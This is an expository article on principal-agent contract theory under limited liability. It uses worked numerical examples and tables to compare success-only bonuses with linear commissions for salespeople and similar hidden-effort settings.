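# Limited liability and success-only pay: when a bonus for success beats a share of the output

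## The basic problem: hidden effort, pay that cannot go below zero, and straight-line contracts

A principal–agent problem arises when a principal pays an agent to do work that the principal cannot watch. For example, shareholders hire a manager, an investor backs an entrepreneur, or a company sends a salesperson to win a client. The agent has to put in the effort, while the principal owns the result, so the two want somewhat different things. Because the principal sees only the result, pay has to depend on it. Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies such arrangements, and Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics for their work on it.

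A principal who wants a simple pay scheme usually chooses between two. One pays a bonus for success and nothing for failure, like a lawyer's "no win, no fee" terms. The other pays a fixed share of the output, like a sales commission. When the principal cannot fine the agent for failing, which scheme is better for the principal depends on details that are easy to miss, and in the simplest case the two are the same.

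### A salesperson and one client

Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018) note in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* that a company can count a salesperson's orders without being able to observe the effort behind them. Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard.

Suppose a company sends a salesperson to win one client worth $10,000. Hard work gives a 60% chance of winning the client, and idling gives 20%. Hard work costs the salesperson $1,000, meaning that $1,000 is the least they would accept in guaranteed pay for the extra hours. The company first offers a contract, which the salesperson accepts or refuses. The salesperson then works hard or idles, the client decides, and the company pays what the contract specifies. *The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001), a standard textbook, also starts with two effort levels and two possible outputs.

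A lost client may be due to laziness or bad luck, because chance also affects the result. If hard work always won the client and idling always lost it, the company could infer the salesperson's effort from the result, and the salesperson would gain nothing by hiding it.

Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about averages, so a 60% chance of $3,000 is worth $1,800 to either of them. Hard work raises the company's average output from $2,000 to $6,000 at a cost of $1,000, so it is worth doing. If the company could observe effort and write it into the contract, it would pay $1,000 for hard work and nothing for idling, and keep $5,000 on average. Economists call the action the parties would choose under those conditions the first best, which here is hard work.

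Since the company cannot observe effort, a flat payment of $1,000 fails. The salesperson pockets it and idles. The contract can only name two payments, w₀ if the client says no and w₁ if the client says yes. Write p₁ for the chance of winning with hard work, p₀ for the chance with idling, c for the cost of hard work and u for the value of the salesperson's next best option. To get hard work, the company has to satisfy two conditions:

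- participation constraint: p₁w₁ + (1 − p₁)w₀ − c ≥ u
- incentive constraint: p₁w₁ + (1 − p₁)w₀ − c ≥ p₀w₁ + (1 − p₀)w₀

The participation constraint requires that the job be worth taking, and the incentive constraint requires that hard work be better for the salesperson than idling. Suppose the salesperson's next best option is worth nothing (u = 0). A bonus of $2,000 for winning the client, with nothing for losing it, satisfies the participation constraint, because hard work brings $1,200 on average, or $200 after the cost of effort. But an idle salesperson still wins the client one time in five, so idling brings $400 on average, and the salesperson takes the job and idles. With a bonus of $3,000, hard work leaves $800 and idling $600, so the salesperson works hard.

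Rearranging the incentive constraint gives a shorter form, (p₁ − p₀)(w₁ − w₀) ≥ c. Only the gap between the two payments affects effort. The level of the payments affects who gets the money and whether the salesperson signs at all. (Where two actions leave the agent equally well off, economists usually suppose that the agent picks the one the principal prefers, on the ground that a tiny change in pay would settle the matter.)

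Under the $3,000 bonus the company keeps $4,200 on average, $800 less than the $5,000 it could keep if it saw the effort. That $800 is the salesperson's rent, the amount they expect to earn above the cost of effort and the value of their next best option. The rent arises because a salesperson who idles still collects the bonus sometimes, so pay that makes hard work attractive must leave a hard worker at least as well off as an idler. A bonus slightly below $3,000 would still motivate hard work and would shrink the rent, but as the $2,000 bonus shows, the company cannot cut it much further.

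### Why pay has a floor

The company could recover the $800 if it were free to lower both payments. It would subtract $800 from each, so the salesperson would receive $2,200 for winning the client and pay the company $800 for losing it. The gap would still be $3,000, so the salesperson would still prefer hard work. The salesperson would now expect to earn exactly the cost of that work, and the company would keep its $5,000.

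Limited liability rules out this move because no payment to the agent may fall below a floor, which is zero unless stated otherwise. In the basic model only the agent has this protection, so the principal may promise a bonus larger than the output.

If pay could go below zero, the choice between a bonus and a share of the output would not matter. The company could start with any pay scheme that gets the salesperson to work hard, lower every payment by the same amount until the salesperson is just willing to sign, and earn the full first-best profit. In the extreme case, the company sells the project to the salesperson for a fixed price. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to Hart and Holmström's prize, describes this arrangement as a franchise contract. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen call this solution "simple but unsatisfying", since salespeople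 do not usually buy the company they work for.

The reasons for assuming that pay cannot go below zero are mostly practical. Few employees could put up a large sum to forfeit if they fail, and most countries have wage laws that set a minimum or restrict what an employer may deduct. Even a wealthy employee could not cover a large enough loss. Dean's lecture slides *Game Theory* (2017) give the example of Lehman Brothers, where nobody could force the manager to pay $300 billion after a bankruptcy. Sappington's *Limited Liability Contracts* lists forms that such limits take in actual agreements, including bankruptcy clauses, terms that let a party break the contract under stated conditions, and corporate charters that cap a stockholder's loss at the value of the shares.

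Setting the floor at zero is a simplification that assumes the agent has no assets to lose. Laffont and Martimort let the agent own assets that can cover a negative payment, which puts the floor below zero. They find that the agent's rent shrinks as these assets grow and disappears once they are large enough. A floor of zero seems about right for a junior salesperson but wrong for a restaurant franchisee with a house to mortgage.

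The floor here applies to the payment, so a salesperson who works hard and loses the client receives nothing and is out the $1,000 that the work cost. A stricter floor would keep the payment minus that cost from falling below zero. In a related model, where the agent privately learns how costly production is, Laffont and Martimort find that a floor on the agent's net gain pushes the high-cost producer's output below the first best, while a floor on payments pushes it above.

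Limited liability is one of two standard ways to make the problem interesting. The other is to assume that the agent dislikes risk, so the principal must pay more to make up for a large gap between the payments. Much of the classic theory takes that route, and real salespeople probably do dislike risk. Sappington assumes risk neutrality to isolate the effect of the floor. Even with a risk-averse agent, economists have needed some limit on punishment. According to the Academy's paper, the economist James Mirrlees showed that in some situations a principal can get almost all of the first best by threatening a very heavy penalty for results that would be highly unlikely if the agent had behaved as agreed. By the paper's own account, contracts in modern societies do not look much like that, and later work concentrated on cases where the principal cannot make such threats.

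The founding papers are by Stephen Ross (1973), Mirrlees (1975), Holmström and Steven Shavell (separately, 1979), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1983), Sappington (*Limited liability contracts between principal and agent*, 1983), and Robert Innes (1990), who derived debt as the best financial contract under limited liability. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) credits Sappington with the model in which both parties are risk-neutral and the principal may not charge the agent. In Sappington's own version, the agent also learns how productive effort will be after signing and before choosing it. As in the example of the salesperson's $800, a principal who cannot fine the agent chooses to accept less than the efficient output in most circumstances, because the efficient contract would leave the agent too much.

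### Why two outcomes always fit a line

Write x for the output and w(x) for the agent's pay. The contracts under comparison are then:

- linear contract, or share: w(x) = αx, a fixed fraction of output and nothing else
- affine contract: w(x) = β + αx, where β is the base pay, which the agent receives whatever happens and which may be negative
- success-only contract: w(x) = b if a stated success occurs, and 0 otherwise

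In everyday terms, a linear contract is a pure commission, and an affine contract is a salary plus commission. A negative β is a fee the agent pays for the right to earn the commission.

Now let output take only two values, x₀ and x₁, with x₁ the larger, and pick any two payments w₀ and w₁ at all. Set

α = (w₁ − w₀) / (x₁ − x₀) and β = w₀ − αx₀.

Then β + αx₀ = w₀ and β + αx₁ = w₀ + α(x₁ − x₀) = w₁, so the affine contract reproduces both payments exactly. Every contract is therefore affine when there are only two output levels, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points. Discussions of bonuses often overlook this.

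If failure is worth nothing to the principal (x₀ = 0), the formula for β reduces to w₀. A success-only contract has w₀ = 0, so β = 0 and the contract is a share of the output. The $3,000 bonus for a $10,000 client is therefore the same contract as a 30% commission. The table lists four contracts for the salesperson. Gains are averages after the cost of effort, and the company's profit is the average under the action the salesperson would choose.

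| Contract | Pay if client is lost | Pay if client is won | Same contract as a line | Gain from hard work | Gain from idling | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 + 0% of output | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Bonus only | $0 | $3,000 | 30% of output | $800 | $600 | $4,200 |
| Salary and bonus | $500 | $3,500 | $500 + 30% of output | $1,300 | $1,100 | $3,700 |
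| Bonus and charge | −$800 | $2,200 | −$800 + 30% of output | $0 | −$200 | $5,000 |

The last three contracts have the same slope and produce the same effort. The company would prefer the one with the charge, but limited liability rules it out. Of the other two, the one without a salary costs the company $500 less, because the salesperson gets the $500 salary whether or not the work gets done.

Computer scientists who study contracts often use this result. *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* (2023) treats it as well known that, with two outcomes, the payment for failure can be set to zero without loss. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026) then describes the whole contract by one number, the share α between 0 and 1. Both papers assume that success is worth 1 to the principal and failure is worth nothing. In *An Introduction to Contract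 Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) state that the optimal contract for binary outcomes is linear. That is correct when failure is worth nothing, but can be wrong otherwise.

So for a single client whom the salesperson either wins or loses, with nothing to show for a loss, a company that debates whether to offer a bonus or a commission is debating the wording. For the choice to affect anyone's money, something in the setting has to change, and it can change in four ways:

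- Failure may still be worth something to the principal, such as a small trial order from a client who turns down the main deal, and a success-only bonus then lies on a line with negative base pay, which no share can match and no affine contract can match either if the parties rule out negative base pay.
- Output may come in more than two grades, and three or more payments need not fit on one line.
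- The agent may make several attempts that each succeed or fail, so that the principal can either pay for every success, which amounts to a share of the total, or hold back the whole bonus unless all of them succeed.
- The agent may be able to advise against the project, which adds a third outcome, a project that never starts, and the contract needs a payment for that too.

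## One project that either succeeds or fails

The simplest project brings the principal an amount v if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A bonus for success is then the same contract as a share of the output, so the principal only has to choose its size. A larger bonus induces more effort but also gives the agent more of the resulting output. The principal therefore often does best with a bonus too small to produce the first-best effort.

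### The smallest bonus that works

The salesperson's $3,000 bonus was more than the company needed to pay. The incentive constraint only requires the payment for success to exceed the payment for failure by c/(p₁ − p₀). With nothing for failure, this gives:

- smallest bonus that motivates hard work: b = c / (p₁ − p₀)
- average pay: p₁b = p₁c / (p₁ − p₀)
- rent: p₁b − c = p₀c / (p₁ − p₀)

The salesperson's bonus could fall to $2,500, which would make average pay $1,500 and the rent $500. The rent equals p₀b, the average pay of a salesperson who makes no effort.

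The rest of this section uses rounder numbers. Suppose hard work succeeds with probability 0.8 and costs the agent 1, while idling succeeds with probability 0.4. The bonus is then 2.5 and average pay is 2, twice the cost of the effort, so the agent's rent is 1.

The likelihood ratio of success, r = p₁/p₀, is how many times more likely success is when the agent works. Dividing the top and bottom of the rent formula by p₀ gives c/(r − 1). Here r is 2, so the rent equals the cost of effort. The salesperson's ratio was 3, so their rent was half the cost of effort. A project that succeeds 8% of the time with hard work and 4% without needs a bonus of 25, but the rent is still 1 because the ratio is still 2. If the project never succeeds without work, the rent is zero.

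Dean works through a case where hard work always succeeds and idling sometimes does. Suppose idling succeeds half the time and work costs the agent 1. The bonus for success is then 2, which leaves the agent a rent of 1. Without a floor on pay, the principal could offer 1 for success and fine the agent 1 for failure. The agent would work, succeed every time and never pay the fine. Limited liability costs the principal 1 here only because it rules out that fine.

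### Why base pay is wasted

If the principal offers base pay w₀ as well as a bonus, subtracting w₀ from the payments for success and failure leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the agent chooses the same effort. The payment for failure falls to zero, and the payment for success stays positive because a contract that motivates work must pay more for success than for failure. The agent still signs, because they could make no effort and still have a chance of earning the bonus. The principal saves w₀ whether the project succeeds or fails, so a contract with positive base pay is never the best one.

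This proof assumes that the agent's next best option is worth nothing. If that option is worth 1 or less, the contract that motivates hard work stays the same, because the 2.5 bonus already leaves the agent a gain of 1. If it is worth 1.5, the principal has to raise average pay by 0.5, and base pay of 0.5 and a larger bonus work equally well. Incentives then cost the principal nothing extra, as Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2010) note in *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem*. The principal has to pay that much to hire the agent anyway, and can arrange the pay so that it also rewards success.

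On a single project with two outcomes, a share of the output differs from a success-only bonus only when failure is worth something, because the share then pays the agent even for failure, which amounts to hidden base pay. Suppose success brings in 8 and failure 2. A success-only bonus of 2.5 still motivates hard work. Average output is 6.8, average pay is 2 and the principal keeps 4.8. To create the same difference of 2.5 between pay for success and pay for failure, a share has to be 2.5/6 of output, or about 42%. The agent then receives 0.83 even for a failure, average pay rises to 2.83 and the principal keeps 3.97.

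A principal who pays nothing and lets the agent idle earns 4.4. So if the principal could offer only shares, the best share would be zero and the agent would not work hard, even though hard work is worth 1.4 more than idling after subtracting the cost of the work. An affine contract with a 42% share and a fee of 0.83 would match the success-only bonus exactly.

### When the principal decides not to pay for effort

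For the project that is worth nothing if it fails, hard work raises the chance of success by 0.4 and costs 1, so it is efficient whenever the value of success, v, is above 2.5. But the principal earns 0.8v − 2 by motivating hard work and 0.4v by paying nothing, so the principal pays for effort only if v is above 5.

When v is between 2.5 and 5, hard work is worth more than it costs, but the principal still prefers an idle agent. At v = 4, for example, the two parties together gain 2.2 from hard work, of which the agent gets 1 and the principal 1.2. With an idle agent they gain only 1.6, but the principal gets all of it.

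In general, the principal pays for effort only if v exceeds p₁c/(p₁ − p₀)². At that threshold, the bonus is a fraction (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the value of success. That fraction is one half here, so the principal does not pay for effort if the bonus needed to induce it is more than half the value of success.

Balmaceda and colleagues measure the damage by dividing the first-best surplus (output minus the cost of effort) by the surplus under the contract the principal chooses. With two effort levels, this ratio cannot exceed 2. To prove this, suppose hard work is efficient but the principal prefers to pay nothing.

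1. The surplus from idling is p₀v, and the principal gets all of it.
2. Since the principal prefers idling, p₀v is at least the profit from motivating hard work, which equals the surplus from hard work minus the rent p₀b.
3. Since hard work is efficient, b is no larger than v, so the rent is at most p₀v.
4. The surplus from hard work is therefore at most p₀v + p₀v, twice the surplus from idling.

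The published version by Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2016), *Bounds on the welfare loss from moral hazard with limited liability*, tightens the limit to 1 + (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, which is 1.5 for chances of 0.8 and 0.4. The example nearly reaches that limit when v is just under 5, because hard work would produce a surplus of almost 3 but the principal accepts a surplus of almost 2.

The ratio can get arbitrarily close to the number of effort levels, so the worst case gets worse as levels are added. The ratio also cannot exceed 1 + ln r, where r is the chance of the best outcome under the highest effort divided by its chance under the lowest. The 2010 paper gives a method for constructing bad cases, and the table applies it to three effort levels and a success worth 1,003.

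| Chance of success | Cost of effort | Surplus | Agent's rent | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.92 | 1.11 | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 98.20 | 2.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 100% | 1,000.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Each step up adds about 1 to the surplus and exactly 1 to the rent, so the principal chooses the lowest effort by a small margin, and the first best would have been worth 2.7 times as much. Few jobs resemble this one, where the agent spends 1,000 to create a surplus of 3. The bound covers the worst case, and the usual loss is probably much smaller.

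The loss is no longer bounded if the minimum wage is higher than what a failed project brings in. In an example from the 2010 paper by Balmaceda and colleagues, rescaled here to whole numbers, failure brings in 6, success brings in 63 and the minimum wage is 36. Careful work succeeds two times in three and costs the agent 42. Ordinary work succeeds half the time and costs 36. Careful work produces 44 on average, 2 more than it costs, but to get it the principal must pay 36 for failure and 72 for success, or 60 on average. Ordinary work produces less than the minimum wage on average. The principal therefore turns the project down, and the two parties lose the whole gain of 2.

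### Effort in small steps

With two effort levels, the principal either gets full effort or gives up on it. Usually, though, an agent can vary effort by small amounts. Suppose the agent chooses the probability of success p directly, at a cost of p², and success is worth 1.

The first best is p = 0.5, where the surplus p − p² reaches its maximum of 0.25. An agent who gets a bonus b for success and nothing for failure maximizes pb − p² and so chooses p = b/2. The principal then earns (b/2)(1 − b).

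| Bonus | Chance of success | Principal's profit | Agent's rent | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.016 | 0.109 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.188 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.141 | 0.234 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The principal's best bonus is 0.5. It gives a success chance of 0.25, a profit of 0.125 for the principal and a rent of 0.0625 for the agent, and total surplus is a quarter below the first best. The agent chooses the first-best p = 0.5 only if the bonus is 1, because the agent then receives everything the extra effort produces, which leaves the principal with nothing.

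Raising the bonus b makes the agent try harder, and each extra success is worth 1 − b to the principal. It also raises the pay for successes that the old bonus would have produced anyway. The two effects cancel out at a bonus of 0.5. To get a success probability of p, the principal has to set b = 2p and pay 2p² on average. This is double the agent's cost, so the principal chooses as though effort were twice as expensive as it is.

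Balmaceda and colleagues compare the principal to a monopsonist, a buyer who has no competitors. In this comparison, the agent sells the chance of success, and the bonus is its price. A monopsonist who has to pay the same price for every unit buys less to keep the price down. An employer who dominates a local labor market hires too few people for the same reason.

### An agent with money to lose

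So far the agent has had nothing to forfeit. Now suppose the agent can lose up to L, for example by putting down a deposit that the principal keeps if the project fails. The project is the same as before, with success worth 1 and effort costing p².

If the payment for success exceeds the payment for failure by g, the agent chooses p = g/2, as before. Before counting the deposit, the agent gains pg − p², which equals p². A deposit of L lowers both payments by L, so the agent signs only if p² is at least L. The principal's profit is p − 2p² + L. What the principal does with the deposit depends on its size:

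- If L is below 1/16, the principal leaves the gap at 0.5. The deposit moves rent from the agent to the principal and has no effect on effort.
- If L is between 1/16 and 1/4, a gap of 0.5 would no longer persuade the agent to sign. The principal widens the gap until p equals the square root of L. Effort now rises with the agent's wealth, and the agent's rent is zero.
- If L is 1/4 or more, the gap is 1 and p is 0.5. In effect the agent buys the project for 0.25 and keeps whatever it earns, so the first best returns.

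| Most the agent can lose | Pay for success | Pay for failure | Chance of success | Principal's profit | Agent's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 0.04 | 0.46 | −0.04 | 0.25 | 0.165 | 0.0225 |
| 0.0625 | 0.4375 | −0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

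Every contract below the first row of the table is affine with negative base pay. A principal would rather hire a wealthier agent, even one who is no more skilled than the others.

In the middle range, a principal who takes a larger deposit must pay the agent more in return, or the agent will turn down the contract. The principal raises the reward for success rather than base pay, because a larger reward also gets more effort. In the example with two effort levels and no deposit, the principal pays for hard work only if success is worth at least 5. Each unit of deposit lowers that threshold by 2.5, so a deposit of 1 brings it to 2.5, the value at which hard work becomes efficient.

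Sappington's 1983 paper follows the same logic, except that the agent learns how productive the work will be after signing but before choosing effort. At signing, both parties share the same beliefs about productivity. Effort and productivity together determine output exactly, so an agent who knows the productivity faces no further uncertainty. The salesperson has to commit to hard work before the client decides, and that work may go unrewarded. Sappington's agent learns of a bad situation before starting work and, in the main case the paper studies, can then quit without penalty.

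If the agent could not quit, the principal would again sell the project for a fixed price. Sappington gives an example in which the agent can quit and two states are equally likely. Producing output x costs the agent x² in the poor state and x²/4 in the good one, so the efficient outputs are 1/2 and 2. An outright sale would earn the principal 0.625, but an agent who discovered that the state was poor would quit rather than lose 0.375.

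The principal can still get the efficient output in both states by paying 1/4 for an output of 1/2 and 19/16 for an output of 2. The second payment has to be that high because an agent in the good state could instead produce 1/2 at a cost of only 1/16 and receive 1/4. The payment for 2 must therefore leave the agent at least the same 3/16 after costs.

The principal does best by asking for an output of 2/7 in the poor state instead of 1/2 and paying 4/49 for it. This makes coasting less attractive, so the payment for an output of 2 falls from 19/16 to 52/49. Average profit rises from about 0.53 to 0.57. If the good state had a probability of 80%, the principal would cut the output in the poor state further, to 1/8, because the lower payment in the good state would apply more often.

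With more than two states, Sappington finds that output is efficient only in the best state, and perhaps in states so poor that producing nothing is efficient. When limited liability binds, the principal always gains from some cut in output. Near the efficient output, the last unit is worth barely more than it costs to make, so a small cut reduces surplus very little and saves much more in rent. The same reasoning explains why the principal stops short of p = 0.5 in the example with effort cost p². As the agent becomes able to bear larger losses, Sappington's outputs move back toward their efficient levels and eventually reach them.

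### One bonus for agents of different ability

All of this assumes that the principal knows the agent's chances of success and cost of effort. When only the agent knows them, a single contract can still be best. Gottlieb and Moreira (2022), in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard*, prove that when a project can only succeed or fail, a risk-neutral principal facing risk-neutral agents with limited liability should offer everyone the same contract, with no base pay and a bonus smaller than what success adds to the principal's output. In other models of such private knowledge, which economists call adverse selection, the principal should usually offer a menu, such as a high bonus for able agents and a safer contract with more base pay for the others.

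A numerical example shows why the menu fails. Success is worth 10. Ann succeeds with probability 0.8 if she works and 0.4 if she idles, and work costs her 1. Bob succeeds with probability 0.5 if he works and 0.2 if he idles, and work costs him 0.6. The principal cannot tell them apart and offers a choice between a bonus of 2.5 for success and a flat payment of 0.7. Ann takes the bonus and works. Bob would gain only 0.65 by taking the bonus and working, so he takes the flat payment and idles. The principal earns 0.2 × 10 − 0.7 = 1.3 from Bob.

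Now the principal withdraws the flat payment. Bob still signs, because the bonus contract cannot lose him money, and he works. The principal earns 0.5 × (10 − 2.5) = 3.75 from him. The increase of 2.45 has two parts:

- Even an idle Bob would now earn 0.5 on average instead of 0.7, which saves the principal 0.2. Bob chose the flat payment because it paid him more, so taking away that choice can only lower what he costs for the same effort.
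- Bob's chance of success rises by 0.3, and the principal keeps 7.5 of each success, which adds 2.25.

The same argument works for any menu whose bonuses are all smaller than the value of success. If the principal keeps only the contract with the highest bonus, each agent works at least as hard as before, and the principal pays each one less for any given effort. This holds however agents differ in their chances and costs, because with two outcomes the same contract gives every agent the strongest incentives. With three or more outcomes, the contract with the strongest incentives may differ between agents, and Gottlieb and Moreira construct a case where the principal should offer each type of agent a separate contract.

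This result requires both hidden effort and limited liability. In one of Gottlieb and Moreira's examples, one agent succeeds with probability 2/3 at an effort cost of 1, another with probability 1/3 at an effort cost of 2/3, and neither is likely to succeed without working. If the principal could observe effort, the best menu would offer the first agent a bonus of 3/2 and the second a flat 2/3 in return for hard work, leaving neither any rent. With hidden effort, both would take the flat payment and idle. Without limited liability, a principal who removed a contract from the menu might lose the agents who had chosen it. The proof also relies on the lowest effort costing the agent nothing. Otherwise, a menu can be better than a single contract even with only two outcomes.

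Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025), in *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, find that a single bonus is also not optimal when the contract covers more than the success of the project. In their model, a buyer orders goods from a seller who privately knows the cost of making each unit. The seller can also make an effort that may reduce a fixed cost of production, and a reduction counts as success. The buyer sets both the quantity and the reward for success, and the best reward varies with the seller's unit cost. Low-cost sellers earn a lot because the buyer does not know how cheaply they produce. The most efficient of them can use those earnings as a deposit, so they exert first-best effort, like the wealthy agent in the table above. High-cost sellers have no such deposit and get weaker rewards.

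### Agents who choose what the principal sees

Since the rent depends on the chances and costs, an agent who can influence them has a reason to make effort harder to motivate. In *Optimal technology design*, Garrett, Georgiadis and colleagues (2023) let the agent design the project by assigning any cost to any distribution of output between 0 and 1. The principal sees the design and then sets the pay. Their example is an entrepreneur who chooses a product and a business model before looking for venture capital.

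They find that the agent can do no better than a project with only two outcomes. Any project with graded output can be changed so that an output of 0.3, for example, becomes a 30% chance of full success. Average output and the cost of effort stay the same, but the principal has weaker evidence of what the agent did, so motivating a given level of effort becomes more expensive. After a further adjustment to the costs, the principal earns as much as before and the agent at least as much.

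The agent's best design makes a success chance of up to 1/e, about 37%, free. Above that, the marginal cost of raising the chance p is 1 − 1/(ep), which rises with p. An agent who expects a bonus b chooses p = 1/(e(1 − b)), so the principal's profit p(1 − b) is 1/e for any bonus between 0 and 1 − 1/e. The principal is therefore willing to offer the largest of these bonuses, about 0.63, which makes success certain. The agent spends about 0.26 on effort and keeps 1/e, the same as the principal.

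That spending is wasted, since the agent could have designed a project that always succeeds at no cost, but then the principal would have paid nothing. If the principal strictly preferred the top bonus to a smaller one, the agent could make low chances of success slightly cheaper to achieve. This would reduce the total cost of certain success without tempting the principal to switch. In the agent's best design, no such changes remain.

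The same calculation gives limits on what the agent can earn from any project whose output never exceeds 1, if the agent has no better option. When the principal earns π, the agent can earn anything from zero to −π ln π, depending on the technology. The project with effort cost p² gave the principal 0.125 and the agent 0.0625, but a different technology could give the agent 0.26 while the principal still earned 0.125.

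Garrett and colleagues assume that designing the project is free and that the principal cannot ask for changes afterwards. They argue that early business decisions are often too expensive to reverse. That seems fair for a finished product but less so for a business plan.

In *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* the agent cannot invent a project but can hide parts of one. A sales representative might underperform on purpose for months so that good results look expensive, or a software developer might conceal a faster way of working. The principal takes what they see for the whole truth and designs the best contract for it. (A principal who suspects hidden options faces a different problem, which a later section covers.)

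How much the agent gains depends on whether the principal can check costs. If the principal can't, the agent can take the whole first-best surplus. In the project with effort cost p², the agent claims that the only alternative to doing nothing is a 50% chance of success at a cost of 0.5. The principal then believes that the work costs as much as it brings in, so paying a bonus of 1 seems no worse than having no project. The agent does the work at its true cost of 0.25 and keeps the surplus. This assumes that an indifferent principal picks the contract the agent prefers, but the agent could avoid the tie by overstating the cost slightly less.

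If the principal can check costs, the agent must carry out any action they disclose, at the disclosed cost. The agent can still hide low-cost actions and waste effort on purpose. The agent is guaranteed at least 1/e of the first-best surplus, while the principal may end up with almost nothing. The principal is guaranteed a minimum profit only if the agent's possible actions do not differ too much in average output. When the best action produces at most ten times as much on average as the worst action other than doing nothing, the principal gets at least 7% of the first-best surplus.

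Disclosure of this kind never helps the principal, but it can increase the total surplus. Applying the paper's formulas to the project with effort cost p² gives a bonus of about 0.86 and a success chance of 0.6. The agent's gain rises from 0.0625 to about 0.156 and the principal's profit falls from 0.125 to about 0.084, so the total rises from 0.1875 to 0.24. The agent hides the efforts of moderate cost that a bonus of 0.5 would have induced, so the principal offers a much larger bonus and gets more effort than the first best. In another of the paper's examples, the cost of effort is proportional to the chance of success, so the principal would normally get the first best and keep all of the surplus, but selective disclosure destroys about a quarter of it.

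## Output in several grades: paying for the top grade or paying a share

A share can cost the principal more than a bonus even when the agent's effort fully determines the output. In an example from *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* by Dütting and colleagues, an agent always produces an output of 1 when idle and 3 when working, and working costs the agent 4/3. The principal can tell from the output whether the agent worked, so it can get the work done by paying 4/3 for an output of 3 and nothing for an output of 1. The agent earns no rent and the principal keeps 5/3.

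Under a share α, a working agent receives 3α and an idle one receives α. The agent works only if 3α − 4/3 is at least α, which requires a share of at least 2/3. At that minimum, the principal keeps a third of 3, or 1. Paying nothing and letting the agent idle also leaves the principal 1, so no share earns the principal more than 1. The loss again comes from paying for the lower output, which earns the agent 2/3 here.

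The better contract can be written as the line (2/3) × output − 2/3, which is a two-thirds commission on output above 1. Dütting and colleagues note that when the lowest output level is not zero, a share of the output above that level replaces a pure share. With two grades of output, the principal can therefore always correct a share by changing where it starts, but with three grades that may not be enough.

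### Three grades and one bonus

In their 2026 survey, Dütting and colleagues use an example in which output is 0, 1 or 7 and the agent has three actions.

| Action | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Average output | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No work | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate work | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Hard work | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The best contract pays 3 for an output of 7 and nothing otherwise. The agent compares:

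- hard work: 5/6 × 3 − 2 = 0.5
- moderate work: 1/2 × 3 − 1 = 0.5
- no work: 0

The agent is indifferent between hard and moderate work and, by the usual assumption, picks the one the principal prefers. Average output is 6 and average pay is 2.5, so the principal keeps 3.5 on average.

The share α must be at least 25% for moderate work to cover its cost. It must be at least 50% for hard work to do as well as moderate work, since 6α − 2 must be at least 4α − 1. The principal keeps 3 either way, as three quarters of 4 with a 25% share or half of 6 with a 50% share. Any other share leaves the principal with less.

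The missing half comes from the pay for an output of 1. Write t₁ and t₇ for the payments for outputs of 1 and 7. The agent prefers hard work to moderate work if

(1/6)t₁ + (5/6)t₇ − 2 ≥ (1/2)t₁ + (1/2)t₇ − 1,

which simplifies to t₇ ≥ t₁ + 3. Every dollar the principal pays for an output of 1 therefore requires another dollar for an output of 7, and average pay for hard work is 2.5 + t₁. The 50% share pays 0.5 for an output of 1, so average pay rises from 2.5 to 3. If the principal adds a consolation payment of 1 for an output of 1 and leaves the bonus at 3, the agent switches to moderate work and the principal keeps only 2.

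The line through the best contract's two payments sets the agent's pay at half the output minus 0.5. At an output of 0, the agent would owe 0.5, which limited liability rules out. The principal can still offer a 50% commission on output above 1 and nothing below that, but this contract is not affine because it bends at an output of 1.

### Which result should earn the bonus

When the agent can only work or idle, a simple rule determines which outcomes the agent should be paid for. Suppose work costs c, and outcome j has probability gⱼ if the agent works and fⱼ if the agent idles. The likelihood ratio of outcome j is rⱼ = gⱼ/fⱼ.

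1. To pay a working agent one dollar on average through outcome j, the principal promises 1/gⱼ dollars if that outcome occurs.
2. An idle agent would collect fⱼ/gⱼ of a dollar from the same promise, which is 1/rⱼ.
3. Each average dollar therefore makes work more attractive than idling by 1 − 1/rⱼ.
4. The total advantage of work has to reach c, so the principal spends least by putting all the pay on the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio r.

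The rent is then c/(r − 1), as for a project that can only succeed or fail. The calculation does not depend on how much the outcome is worth to the principal. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) calls a contract that pays for only one outcome a single-outcome payment contract, and cites Laffont and Martimort's textbook for the two-action rule. Kim's earlier *Limited Liability and Bonus Contracts* (1997) has a related result, that a bonus is the most efficient form of pay for a risk-neutral agent with limited liability.

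The outcome with the highest likelihood ratio need not be the most valuable. Suppose the salesperson's client can refuse, place a standard order worth $10,000 or place a large order worth $100,000. Without effort, the chances of these outcomes are 70%, 20% and 10%. With effort, which costs the salesperson $1,200, they are 10%, 80% and 10%. Large orders depend only on the client's budget. The likelihood ratio is 4 for a standard order and 1 for a large one, so a bonus for large orders, however big, gives the salesperson no reason to work.

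| Contract | Average pay | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No pay, no effort | $0 | $12,000 |
| 20% commission | $3,600 | $14,400 |
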